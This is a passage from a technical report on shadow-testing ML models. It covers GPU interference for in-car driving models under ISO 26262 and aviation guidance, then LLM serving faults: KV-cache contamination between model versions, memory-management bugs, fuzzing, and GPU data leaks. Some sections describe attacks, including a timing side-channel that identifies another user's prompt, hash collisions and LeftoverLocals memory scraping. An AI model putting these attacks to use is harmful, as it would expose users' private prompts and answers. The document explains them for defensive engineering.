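Reserving part of the GPU can also slow the live model. ConvNeXt Large, one of the biggest models in the test, could run 33 times a second (about 30 ms per image) on the whole Orin Nano GPU but only 18 times a second (about 56 ms) on half of it. At the slower speed, a live model with a 50 ms deadline would miss it on every image, even with nothing running on the other half. Green Contexts can't give the candidate a smaller share on this board, because the minimum is four compute units and the GPU has eight. MIG, Nvidia's hardware partitioning, also separates memory and kept timeouts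 near zero for a medium-sized model on a data-centre GPU, but the Jetson boards don't support it.

Moving the candidate to a different accelerator on the same chip would free the GPU's compute units, but *Shared Memory-contention-aware Concurrent DNN Execution for Diversely Heterogeneous System-on-Chips* (2023) describes how such accelerators still slow each other down through shared memory. The CPU can also be a bottleneck. In *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025), an image model's timing on the Orin Nano stayed stable with one or two processes, but when more ran, they had to take turns.

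None of these experiments paired a driving model with its own shadow candidate. The mechanism still applies, because memory channels and power limits work the same way for any two programs, but the percentages don't carry over. They are also hard to predict. Liu and colleagues' predictor had an average error of 4.3% for the urgent model's latency when it had trained on the models involved. When it had trained only on other models, its error on pairs involving Llama language models was 30.2%, which fell to 13.5% after 100 further experiments per pair. A candidate with new weights but the same structure should be easier to predict than one with a new design.

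### Freedom from interference under ISO 26262

The live model needs "freedom from interference", a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains that one element is free from interference from another if no failure of the second can cause the first to fail. The standard rates software by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which determines how rigorously engineers have to develop it.

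*Overview of Functional Safety Measures in AUTOSAR* (AUTOSAR, 2024), a guide from the industry partnership that standardises car software, describes two options for developers when software with different ratings runs together. They can develop all of it to the highest rating present, or ensure that lower-rated software doesn't interfere with higher-rated software. Developing every experimental candidate to the live model's rating would defeat much of the purpose of a shadow test, so a manufacturer would probably choose to show freedom from interference.

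The standard's examples of interference cover three areas, and a shadow model could cause trouble in each:

- **Memory:** it could overwrite the live model's data or read it halfway through an update.
- **Timing and execution:** it could block the live model or take processor time that the live model needs.
- **Exchange of information:** it could delay sensor messages, or its own commands could reach a program that mistakes them for the live model's.

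The most familiar remedy is memory protection, in which the operating system puts programs in separate partitions so that code in one can't modify memory in another. The team can also give the candidate read-only copies of the sensor data and no way to send messages to the controls.

Timing is harder to control. AUTOSAR's operating system can limit how long a task runs, how long it holds a shared resource and how often it starts. A separate watchdog checks that programs reach certain points on time. If one doesn't, the response can range from local recovery to resetting the whole controller. If a frozen shadow model triggered a reset, the live model would stop too. Time budgets also don't limit memory traffic, so a shadow model could stay within its budget and still slow the live model by competing for the memory channels.

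In that case the candidate would be working as intended, while the standard's definition concerns failures. But the standard lists "incorrect allocation of execution time" among its timing faults, so a safety engineer would probably treat the slowdown as a mistake in how the team divided the computer's time.

Analog Devices, a chipmaker, explains that ISO 26262 requires a dependent failure analysis, in which engineers examine whether a fault in any lower-rated part could make a higher-rated part fail. For a shadow model, the analysis would have to cover the cache, memory channels, clock and power supply it shares with the live model. A common way of separating car software may not help much. *Towards Mixed-Criticality Software Architectures for Centralized HPC Platforms in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a design that runs safety-critical tasks on a real-time operating system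 and heavy computation on Linux. A live driving model is both safety-critical and computationally heavy, and if it runs on Linux, the shadow model will run there too.

### The aviation guidance on multicore processors

Aviation regulators are more explicit about slowdowns that happen when nothing has failed. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), describes one acceptable way to show that aircraft software is safe on a processor with several active cores. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a counterpart, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). Neither applies to cars, but the European text gives a good idea of what a demanding assessor would ask about a shadow model.

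For the more critical software, EASA expects developers to identify every "interference channel", such as a shared cache or memory, and verify that their remedy for each one works. They must also show that the programs' combined demands stay within the processor's capacity in the worst case. Unless they have dealt with the interference, they must test the software with everything else running in the final configuration. They may test programs separately if the platform has robust partitioning, meaning that no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, whatever the other cores are doing.

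Under these rules, each new shadow candidate would change the final configuration, so without robust partitioning the team would have to repeat the live model's timing tests every time. It could instead test once against an artificial load heavier than any candidate's. But if that load slowed the live model by a factor of 2.5, as the memory-writing programs did in the 2019 experiment, the 35 ms computation would take 87.5 ms, and few manufacturers would want to buy a computer fast enough to make up for the slowdown.

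Under the guidance, developers should also declare features that change the processor's speed during operation, which would include the clock drops on the Orin Nano. The guidance makes an exception for some co-processors and graphics processors controlled by another core, but only where the cores are linked by conventional data buses rather than shared memory or cache. This exception seems a poor fit for a Jetson, whose processor and GPU use the same memory.

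A shadow model could probably satisfy both documents on a computer with separate memory channels and a guaranteed power budget for the live model. On an ordinary shared chip, the memory and message requirements look achievable, but the timing evidence would be much harder to produce.

### Real roads without consequences

On-board testing runs the candidate on the hardware it would later use, with images from the car's actual cameras, including dirt and glare. These conditions are hard to reproduce elsewhere. A large fleet also encounters rare situations that a few test cars might not meet for years. For these reasons, Tesla emphasised "real-world and real-time conditions" in its letter.

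The main objection to shadow mode is that the candidate's decisions never change what the car meets next. Suppose a candidate steers 0.1 degrees too far to the left. At 30 metres per second, the car would drift about 5 cm a second and, without correction, would be a metre off course after 20 seconds. In shadow mode, the live driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the log contains a long series of tiny disagreements and engineers never find out whether the candidate would have recovered.

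The same problem affects estimates of accidents avoided. If the candidate would have braked and the driver didn't, the estimate depends on what the car behind would have done. Human drivers also make mistakes, although *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow mode as using their decisions as a reference for training. These problems matter less for perception. Failing to detect a pedestrian in an image is an error whoever is driving, but the test covers only the views from the live driver's route.

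A manufacturer can learn how a model handles the results of its own decisions only by letting it drive, in simulation or on the road. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for European approval of its supervised driving system, draws on nearly 2 billion miles the system drove in 2025 with a human ready to intervene. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons with manual driving don't control for traffic density, weather or time of day.

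A shadow test may also misjudge the candidate's speed. Because the candidate runs at low priority, it can miss deadlines that it would meet if it were live. Scenes with more objects usually need more computation, so pausing the candidate when the computer is busy, as Uber can do with its shadow models, would remove many of the most crowded scenes from the test. Before treating a clean log as a pass, engineers should count the images the candidate skipped and check whether they come mostly from crowded junctions.

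## Two versions of a model sharing one store of cached state

Language models that share a store of cached results can change each other's answers, whereas a shadow model in a car can delay the live model but doesn't change what it computes. A server running the test copy may load intermediate results that the live version computed, or the live server may load the copy's. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this provenance-blind reuse, because the server looks up stored results without checking which version and settings produced them.

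### Local caches and shared stores

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. Serving programs like vLLM and SGLang therefore keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them whenever a later prompt begins the same way. Only requests sent to the same worker can use that worker's cache.

A shared store keeps cached state outside the worker that computed it, so all the workers can reuse it. LMCache, Mooncake and SGLang's HiCache all provide one. AWS's *Setting up tiered KV cache* describes a commercial service with two cache layers, in which one replica of a model can read cached state for text that another replica has processed. Stored state can also outlast the workers that wrote it. MinIO's *vLLM + MemKV* describes a storage product whose entries survive restarts of both vLLM and LMCache.

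A worker finds an entry using a lookup key (unrelated to the keys inside the KV cache). Software called a connector makes the lookup key by hashing the prompt's tokens into a short code that is almost certainly different for any other text. Song and colleagues read the source code of three connectors for vLLM. LMCache's lookup key combined the token hash with the model's name, the number format of the cache and some details of how the model was spread over GPUs. None of the three connectors included the version of the weights, their precision or the adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a base model for a task.

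vLLM's local cache does keep adapters apart. It has no need to record the version of the weights, because a worker normally runs only one version until it restarts. The omission matters only once workers with different versions use the same store.

### One prompt, two versions

Suppose version A of a chatbot is live and candidate B runs as a shadow model on a different GPU. B is A after another night of training. They share a model name and a store, which holds state in chunks of 256 tokens, the default in LMCache's *Configuration Reference*. A user sends a prompt with 600 tokens of standing instructions and a 60-token question.

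1. A's worker finds nothing for this prompt in its local cache or the store, so it processes all 660 tokens and answers the user.
2. The worker writes the state for the first 512 tokens, which fill two chunks, to the store.
3. The service sends a copy of the prompt to B. B's local cache is empty, so its connector hashes the same tokens, adds the same model name and gets the same two lookup keys.
4. The store returns A's state, which loads without an error because it has the right shape.
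5. B's worker processes the other 148 tokens with B's weights and generates an answer, which the team logs as B's.

In each attention layer, A's worker computed a key and a value for token i as

k_i = h_i W_K and v_i = h_i W_V

where h_i is the layer's input for that token and W_K and W_V are matrices of A's weights. To process a new token, B's worker computes a query q from B's weights. It gives token i a weight proportional to exp(q · k_i / √d), where d is the length of a key, and then averages the values using these weights. So it compares B's query with A's keys and averages A's values, which neither version would do alone. If the extra training changed the weights only a little, the result may be close to B's own, but there is no guarantee.

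*LiveLoRA* (2026), a paper on updating adapters while keeping the conversation so far, calls a state "version coherent" when the adapter, the cache and the scores for the next token all belong to one version. B's answer comes from a mixture of versions, so it is a poor guide to how B would behave on its own.

This failure is especially likely when the two models are nearly identical. An unrelated model would normally have a different name, which gives different lookup keys, or a cache of a different shape, which wouldn't load. A retrained candidate often has the same name and cache shape as the live model. Unrelated services also rarely receive the same 512 tokens, whereas a shadow deployment sends every duplicated prompt to both versions.

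Whichever version writes an entry first can contaminate the other. If B reads A's state, its logged answers may move towards A's, making the two versions seem to agree more than they do. If B's worker processes a prompt first, A's worker may read B's state and give a user an answer that depends partly on an untested model, which shadow deployment is supposed to prevent.

### Measured effects of the wrong state

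Song and colleagues had one worker fill a store under one configuration, then had a worker on another GPU request the same tokens under a different configuration. They compared the second worker's answers with those it gave when the store was off. They also had it read from a store it had filled itself, to check that reuse alone did no harm. The tests covered vLLM and two releases of SGLang, with 12 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in more than 160 configurations. The setup closely resembles a live system and its copy, although all the workers ran on a single machine.

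Song and colleagues trained pairs of versions to disagree so that they could measure contamination between them. One version labelled reviews as positive or negative in the usual way, and the other swapped the labels. The table gives the accuracy of the version that read from the store, judged by its own labelling rule. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the other version's cached state had no effect.

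| Engine | Model | Store off | With the other version's state | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 89.3% | 75.0% | below 0.001 |
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.7% | 90.0% | 0.004 |
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-14B | 95.7% | 91.0% | 0.003 |
| vLLM | Qwen2.5-32B | 95.7% | 94.3% | 0.39 |
| SGLang | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.2% | 86.5% | 0.014 |
| SGLang | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 0.63 |

Larger models lost less accuracy, even though workers under vLLM loaded the wrong state on about 92% of prompts at every model size. In another test, Song and colleagues reversed the roles, and the normal version's accuracy fell from 97% to 90% when it read state from the swapped one. So sharing state can harm either the live version or the test version.

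The loss also depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 71%, which could be chance. The cached question was only about 70 tokens long, and the model worked out its reasoning afresh. An instruction-tuned model read state from its base model on 18 of 20 prompts and still scored 94%. Song and colleagues conclude that harm appears only where the versions disagree about an answer that the cached text determines. Versions trained to give opposite answers are close to a worst case, so the losses in the table probably overstate the effect of an ordinary nightly update.

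Mismatched adapters did more damage. On 100 short reviews, an adapter trained to swap the labels scored 94% alone and 64% when it reused cached state from the normal adapter. Reusing that state changed 32 answers from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. SGLang 0.5.20 avoids this by adding an identifier to the lookup key, based on the adapter's name and path. But when Song and colleagues replaced an adapter's files at the same path, the new adapter received the old one's state. A team that overwrites its adapter every night could have this problem every day.

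In a separate test, accuracy fell from 92% to 76% when the cached state for only the first 33 tokens came from the other configuration, and it stayed at about that level when the state for all 220 did. Reusing cached state for shared standing instructions could therefore cause most of the accuracy loss, even if every user's question is new.

The worst results came from incompatible cache formats. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell to zero, from as high as 94%, and accuracy on reviews fell to about 47%, no better than guessing. For example, bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits per number but divide them differently between the number's size and its digits. A 0.5 written in bfloat16 reads as 1.75 in float16, and a 4 reads as 2.25. These failures occurred on SGLang but not on LMCache, which already included the number format in its lookup key. A test copy that gets every problem wrong is unlikely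 to pass, so these failures are easy to notice.

Mixed weight precision had a much milder effect. One worker stored its weights in 8 bits and the other in 16, with the same cache format in both. Reading the other worker's state changed 34 of 40 outputs, but Song and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy on any task. This is reassuring for users, but it is still a problem for a team testing how weight compression changes a model's outputs. If the compressed copy reads state from the uncompressed live model, the comparison no longer measures the effect of compression alone.

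### Old state in updated models

Tests on successive releases of real models give a better idea of ordinary updates. In *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026) deliberately loaded the old version's cache into the new version. They filled prompts with short records and asked the model for the value in one of them, with 192 questions at each prompt length.

With prompts of about 32,000 tokens, an update of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 98% with both its own cache and its predecessor's. GLM-5.3 scored 86% with its own cache and 91% with its predecessor's. An update of Qwen3-30B fell from 55% with its own cache to 13% with its predecessor's. The team had no simple way to predict these outcomes from the version numbers.

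An update of DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better with the old cache because the older version was better at this task. At 16,000 tokens, the update's accuracy rose from 51% to 65%. At 32,000, the old cache turned 24 wrong answers into right ones and 13 right answers into wrong ones. In a shadow test, the old cache would raise the new version's score. The new version might pass, go live and then get worse as the old entries disappeared from the store.

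A more extreme example was the base model behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has had no training in following instructions. It usually repeated the question and scored 0% with its own cache, but with the finished model's cache and no change to its weights, it scored 91% on prompts of about 2,000 tokens. That cache held the finished model's processing of the instructions as well as the records, so a team that tested the base model this way would greatly overestimate its ability.

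Checking only the average score or the first token can also miss changes in individual answers. On one set of questions about long documents, 46% of the updated model's answers began with the same token under both caches and then diverged, yet the average score barely changed. In another set, one question asked where a man's father had died. The updated model correctly answered Washington, D.C. with its own cache, but with the old one it answered St. Louis, Missouri, which the document linked to the son.

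A test copy that reads the live system's cached state will also look faster than it would with an empty store. On three sets of questions with long prompts, reading old state made the first token arrive between 2.1 and 5.1 times as fast.

### Rolling updates and cold caches

How often a worker reads the wrong state depends mainly on how often it has to read from the shared store. Song and colleagues tested 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model, both using the same eight sets of standing instructions. When one version had processed all the prompts beforehand, the other read the first version's state on 167 of 200 requests. When both had been running long enough to fill their local caches, this happened on 3 of 200.

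They treat the higher figure as an upper bound for ordinary use, but replaying recorded prompts through a test copy comes close to that arrangement. The lower figure counts only reads from the store. If a worker keeps what it loads in its local cache, later prompts with the same beginning could reuse the wrong state without reading from the store again.

In a rolling update, a team replaces workers a few at a time, so the old and new versions run side by side for a while. Song and colleagues had an old worker fill the store, then sent a mix of traffic to both versions. With a quarter of the traffic going to the new version, overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 92% when the lookup keys distinguished the versions. A worker that joined partway through had an empty local cache, so it read the store on every request. It received the old version's state on all 100 requests and scored 73% instead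 of 92%. A newly started test copy also has an empty local cache, so its first results may be the least reliable.

The same update can contaminate the old version. If the new version performs badly and the team withdraws it, its entries may remain in the store, where the old version's workers can read them. Restarting those workers would then make things worse, because it would empty their local caches and they would read more from the shared store.

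### Salts and permission to share

Sometimes the stored state is correct but the requester has no right to use it. A customer may not want others to benefit from its cached prompts or learn about them. The customer can add a salt, a value that the server includes in the lookup key so that requests with different salts can't share entries. W&B's *Prefix caching* describes this option for customers of its hosted models.

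vLLM uses the salt in its local cache, but the three connectors that Song and colleagues examined dropped it. This allowed an attacker on a different worker to discover what a victim had asked. The attacker sent a list of candidate prompts and measured how long the first token took, since a cached prompt gets a faster reply. With up to ten candidates, the attack always identified the victim's prompt. With 100 candidates it succeeded 93% of the time, against 1% for guessing. Heavy load on the store hid the difference in timing. SGLang 0.5.20 includes the salt in both layers, but the earlier release that Song and colleagues tested did not.

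A test copy could reopen this leak by accident. If a team replays users' prompts without their salts, the copy may write unsalted entries for private prompts to the shared store, where an attacker could look for them.

### A rule for lookup keys

Song and colleagues propose a rule that covers both correctness and permission. Let x be the prompt's tokens and c a configuration, consisting of the adapter, weight version, weight precision, cache format and salt. KV(x, c) is the state that a worker computes, and Key(x, c) is its lookup key. For any prompt x and any two configurations c1 and c2:

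- If KV(x, c1) ≠ KV(x, c2), then Key(x, c1) ≠ Key(x, c2).
- If c1 and c2 may not share, then Key(x, c1) ≠ Key(x, c2).

Two customers who use the same model with different salts produce identical state from the same input. That state would be valid for either customer, but they are not allowed to share it. A company's own versions A and B may be allowed to share state, but A's state is not valid for B.

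An exact clone's cached state is valid for the live system, so whether the two should share a cache depends on the purpose of the test. If the clone reads the live system's entries, it doesn't recompute them, and a corrupted entry can produce the same wrong answer in both. A team that wants the clone as an independent check should prevent sharing by giving the clone a different salt.

The rule also requires all workers to give the same configuration the same identity, because a random lookup key for every request would satisfy the other two conditions but make reuse impossible. This takes care, since two workers may assign different internal numbers to the same adapter. In vLLM, the part of the program that writes stored state also didn't reliably know the adapter or salt. If only the part that looks up state includes them in its keys, the keys never match and the store is useless.

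With the rule in place, workers stopped reading state from other configurations in all the tested cases, and they could still share state when their configurations matched. But the rule covers only the settings that engineers list. Song and colleagues wrote a checker that changes one setting at a time and reports any that alters the state but not the lookup key, but it can't test a setting that nobody included. For example, the five settings don't include the attention code, even though Wu and Xu's two implementations sometimes predicted different next tokens.

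Song and colleagues measured no delay from the fix beyond normal variation between runs, and the average change was at most about a third of a millisecond. But the fix does use more storage, because each version needs its own entries. In one test, these took up 214 MB for one configuration, 428 MB for two and 856 MB for four. When the extra entries no longer fitted in a store of fixed size, the wait for the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds and throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests a second. So a test copy with correct lookup keys can still slow the live system by pushing out its entries.

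One way to save space is to recompute only part of the old state. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied 72 kinds of adapter update and found that the old state was good enough to reuse unchanged in 37. Another 18 required recomputing only some of the affected layers, and the other 17 required recomputing all of them. Partial recomputation suits a live service that can tolerate small differences, but it is less suitable for a test copy, where those differences may be what the team wants to measure.

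### A separate store or a separate namespace

LMCache has closed some of the gaps that Song and colleagues found. When it runs as a standalone server, its lookup key now includes the adapter and the model's revision, but this separates versions only under documented conditions that a test copy could easily fail to meet. vLLM sends the revision only if the team specifies one at startup. For a model loaded from a local folder, LMCache uses the revision exactly as the team typed it, so a candidate retrained overnight could keep the old version's label. LMCache identifies the adapter by its name and path, so replacing the files at the same path would probably still cause contamination. Older LMCache servers ignore the adapter and revision information.

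Upgrading doesn't remove contaminated entries. LMCache advises clearing persistent storage, but the clear command in LMCache's *Overview* empties only the memory tier. A team that ran only this command could load the old entries back from disk.

A simpler precaution is to give the test copy a separate namespace by adding a label, such as "shadow", to every lookup key it uses. LMCache lets users attach such labels to requests. The copy and the live system then never share entries, so the team doesn't have to identify every setting that might affect the cached state. They still compete for space, although LMCache can limit the storage used under each label.

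LMCache also has a setting that makes a worker ignore stored state and process the whole prompt itself. Using it for the copy would keep the live system's state out of the test. But it doesn't stop the copy from writing to the store, and LMCache warns users not to rely on the corresponding setting for writes. The live system could still read what the copy wrote unless the two use separate labels.

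A separate store gives the strongest protection, because the copy can't push entries out of the live store or overload it. The separate store needs its own memory and starts empty, so the team should let it fill before measuring the copy's speed. If the copy receives only a tenth of the traffic, it will also receive fewer repeated prompts and may look slower than it would in live use.

Lookup keys based on the contents of the weights have one advantage over a "shadow" label. When the candidate goes live, its workers can reuse the entries it stored during the test, whereas with the label they would have to compute those entries again. For most tests, the extra computation seems worthwhile to know that the candidate's answers came from the candidate alone.

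## Serving-software faults that mix up requests

Even a server that runs only one version of a model can give a request the wrong cached state if its software assigns memory incorrectly. Test requests on a live server can trigger such errors and harm users. The errors may never appear on a separate copy with little traffic.

### How a server divides its memory

When a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang starts, it reserves one large area of GPU memory for the KV cache and divides it into small blocks of equal size. In vLLM, a block holds the keys and values for 16 tokens. For each request, the program keeps a block table, which lists the request's blocks in order. It also counts how many requests are using each block, so it can reuse the block when the count falls to zero. Before each round of computation, it copies the relevant part of the table to the GPU, which uses it to find where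 to read and write.

Suppose there are four blocks, numbered 0 to 3. Ana's prompt has 32 tokens and gets blocks 0 and 1. Ben's prompt begins with the same 16 tokens of standing instructions, so it shares block 0 and gets block 2 for the rest. The counts are now 2, 1, 1 and 0. Both requests may read block 0, but neither may write to it.

Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGUARD*, describe real bugs that break these rules. Three of them would affect Ana and Ben as follows:

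- The program moves Ben's writing position back too far, and his next token overwrites part of block 0. Ana, Ben and anyone who later uses the same instructions now read the wrong state.
- Ana and Ben finish, and the program should keep block 0 for later prompts with the same instructions. It marks the block as free but still lists it as holding the instructions. Carl's request overwrites it, and Dina, whose prompt begins with the instructions, gets Carl's data.
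- The server has moved two of Ana's old blocks to main memory to save space. When she returns, it loads only one of them but marks both as ready, so her request reads whatever the other block held before.

These mistakes can happen without causing a crash, because every address is inside the reserved area and the data has the right shape. The model keeps running and usually produces fluent text. A tester's request can therefore change the answer a customer gets from the same server without either of them seeing an error message.

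### Thirty-seven bugs, most of them silent

Cheong and colleagues collected 29 bugs of this kind, seven from vLLM's repair history and 22 from SGLang's. They ran the faulty and repaired versions on the same requests. Most of the bugs produced no visible symptom, but some did a lot of damage. In one vLLM bug, the server padded its batches to a fixed size with dummy rows that still contained old addresses. In each run, these rows accessed other requests' blocks 276 times, and 30 of 64 answers differed from the repaired version's.

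Standard tools for finding memory errors miss these bugs. Nvidia's Compute Sanitizer checks for accesses outside the memory a program has reserved, but it treats the whole KV cache as one valid area. Its check for reads of memory that was never written to also misses them, because it counts a block as written once any earlier request has used it to store data.

KVGuard, the checker that Cheong and colleagues built, keeps a small record for each block, listing which requests may read or write it and which entries the server has filled since last assigning it. KVGuard checks these records when the server assigns a block, builds or copies a block table, or reads or writes an entry. It detected all 29 old bugs and eight new ones, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, with no false alarms in the tests.

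One of the new bugs left a request waiting forever even though blocks were free. Another affected the next answer in a conversation. Two others had no visible effect because the GPU code discarded the stale or unfilled entries before using them. A later change to that code could make either of these two bugs produce wrong answers, so a server can pass its tests for months and then fail after an update to another part of the program.

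### Tests made of overlapping requests

Tests that send one request at a time can't find a fault that depends on two requests overlapping. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a program that searches for such faults by fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of varied inputs and watching for failures. Each input is a timed sequence of events that specifies when each request starts, how long its prompt is and whether the client cancels or disconnects.

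GRIEF shifts the timing of events in a sequence, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different sequences. It keeps the sequences that cause odd behaviour or put the server under pressure, and varies them further. Some combinations fill the cache and then put it under heavy load. The prompts are artificial, with a shared beginning and different endings, so GRIEF can control which requests should share cached state. It can also send an identical prompt under different conditions and compare the answers.

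A changed answer doesn't prove that the server mixed anything up, because ordinary rounding differences can also change a model's choice of token. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious sequence with random sampling turned off and finds the first position, p, where the new answer differs from the original. It then calculates

Δ = L_p(new token) − L_p(original token)

where L_p is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token at that position during the replay. If the original token is still among the likeliest few and Δ is below a set limit, GRIEF dismisses the difference as a near tie. For example, if the new token has a probability of 41% and the original 40%, Δ is about 0.02. If the original has only 0.1%, Δ is about 6, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The rule can miss real corruption that happens to tip a near tie, but it spares developers many false reports.

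Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours on each of vLLM and SGLang, using a small model with half a billion parameters. They report 15 suspected faults, of which developers have confirmed 10. Their breakdown by type covers only 13 of the 15:

| Type of fault | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or failed isolation | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 |

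### The same sum with different neighbours

Zhao and colleagues tested whether corrupted state could affect users by giving a larger model, Qwen3-8B, school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times alone, ten times beside a normal request and ten times beside a request that triggered a suspected vLLM bug.

One problem described a woman who receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a baby shower and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model gave the correct total, 87, every time. When it ran alongside the triggering request, the model answered 63 every time because it left out the friend's 24. In another case, the model found the right answer but then kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. Running alongside normal requests did not cause these errors. The server rarely returned a malformed response.

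Zhao and colleagues also replaced the triggering prompt with two unrelated texts. The affected answers stayed bit-for-bit identical, so the neighbouring request's text was not leaking into them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the request had instead disturbed the server's stored state.

That explanation is now in doubt. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the bug as disputed. The proposed repair didn't work, and a third party suggests that vLLM may have grouped the requests differently, which changes the rounding. The two published answers to the outfits problem are consistent with this. They first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", wordings that the model could easily have rated almost equally likely, and the arithmetic goes wrong only later. Identical answers beside three different neighbouring requests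 would also fit, if the three prompts were the same size. vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests, and repeating the experiment with that setting on would be a good way to test this.

Even if rounding was the cause, the user still got a wrong answer because of another request. The evidence that serving programs mix up cached state is stronger for the bugs in Cheong and colleagues' catalogue, because KVGuard recorded the improper accesses as well as the changed answers.

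### Starved requests and a delayed crash

The most extreme slowdown GRIEF found was in vLLM. When Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send ordinary requests, the median time to the first token was 12.1 milliseconds. Then a ninth client sent valid requests, one at a time, for 47 minutes. In that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds.

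Zhao and colleagues give the increase as 1,361-fold, although the two medians imply about 1,550-fold. Both figures understate the harm because they leave out requests that never received a token. The server didn't crash or report an error, and the wait returned to about 12 milliseconds once the extra client stopped.

The GPU was partly idle during the slowdown. The extra requests gave the CPU more work in the loop that starts each round of computation for all users, and the operating system kept pausing that loop. vLLM's own fair-scheduling methods couldn't help while the loop was paused. A tester trying unusual but permitted settings on a live server, one request at a time, could stop the service this way with little traffic.

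GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang, in about two minutes, on a server that was handling several adapters. Replaying the same sequence of requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. SGLang could handle each request alone, and it crashed only when several kinds of pressure coincided. The server kept answering normally for a short time after the damage, so the last entries in its log were mostly successful requests. On a server with both test and live traffic, engineers could easily blame the wrong request.

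### Another user's result

A user can also receive someone else's answer. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes a vLLM flaw that could give a request part or all of another user's result from the same batch. The GPU code calculated where to find each piece of input, but the result could exceed the largest number the program had room for and wrap round to a much smaller one. With 32 bits, for instance, 4,294,967,296 becomes 0, which would send the code back to the start of the batch and possibly to another user's data.

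vLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.27.0. OSV rates it as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10, and considers an attack difficult. But the mix-up doesn't require an attacker. If a team had put test and live requests in the same batch, a customer could have received a tester's result, or a customer's private answer could have ended up in the test logs. Separate cache labels for the test copy would not have prevented this, because the error was in the batch computation and not in the cache.

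Requests can also get the wrong cached state when two different inputs produce the same lookup key. Wu, Ying and colleagues found in *Cache Me, Catch You* that several serving programs used fast hash functions for which an attacker could deliberately find different texts with the same hash. vLLM hashed only the raw pixel values of images, not their dimensions, so different images could also match by accident. A plain white image 100 pixels wide and 200 high would have matched one 200 wide and 100 high, and a tester might send blank images like these.

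vLLM has since changed how it hashes images so that their shape counts. For text, it added an optional random salt and later the option of SHA-256, a hash function designed to make matches practically impossible to find. Wu and colleagues put the extra cost of SHA-256 at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or at most about 0.13 milliseconds for a prompt of 660 tokens.

### LeftoverLocals

All these faults occur within one serving program, but an older flaw let data pass between separate programs on the same GPU. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits describes how it read data that other programs had left in local memory, the small, fast memory a GPU uses for work in progress. On affected GPUs, nothing reliably cleared this memory between one program's turn and the next.

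On one AMD graphics card, a second program could collect about 5.5 MB at a time, or 181 MB during a single query to a seven-billion-parameter language model. This was enough to reconstruct the chatbot's answers with only a few words missing, repeated or wrong. Trail of Bits found the flaw on AMD, Apple and Qualcomm devices, and Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. Nvidia and Arm reported that their devices did not have it.

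Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm issued a firmware update for some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode, available from May 2024, that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. It is off by default, and AMD expects it to reduce performance. A later AMD bulletin, *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE*, covers a second flaw, which involves data left in the GPU's much larger main memory. Linux has included a fix since kernel version 6.10, and AMD's Instinct data-centre chips did not have this flaw.

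A team has no reason to make its own test copy search for leftover data, so the spying attack mostly doesn't apply. But a bug in the copy could have a similar effect. If the copy's code reads local memory before writing to it, it may get zeros when the copy runs alone and fragments of live data when the copy shares an affected GPU. The bug would behave differently in the two settings, and a debugging tool that saves the copy's memory could also save users' data. AMD's special mode would prevent this, but it would also stop the live system and the copy from running at the same time, which is much of the reason for putting them on one GPU.

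### Looking for faults away from users

Testers send heavy loads and malformed inputs to make the software fail. On a shared server, any fault they trigger this way can also hurt users. Zhao and colleagues recommend running GRIEF only on isolated test systems, with limits on the rate of requests and enough logging to trace a failure.

How much isolation a team needs depends on the fault. If test requests go to the live server, anything from a cache block assigned to the wrong request to a crash can affect users. If the copy runs as a separate program on the same machine, it has its own cache and block tables, so a wrong assignment stays inside the copy. The copy can still take processor time from the loop that drives the live server, so only a separate machine removes both problems.

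A test copy on a separate machine is a poor place to find these faults if it receives little traffic. Suppose a fault occurs when two particular kinds of request overlap, and requests arrive independently. With a tenth of the live traffic, each kind is a tenth as common, so the overlap is about a hundredth as common. A fault that occurs 20 times a day on the live system would then occur on the copy about once every five days. If the fault required three kinds of request to overlap and was just as frequent on the live system, it would occur on the copy about once every 50 days.

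OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* describes a vLLM check against invalid data that could fail when the server processed several parts of a prompt at once. A tester who sent the invalid data one piece at a time would have seen the check work.

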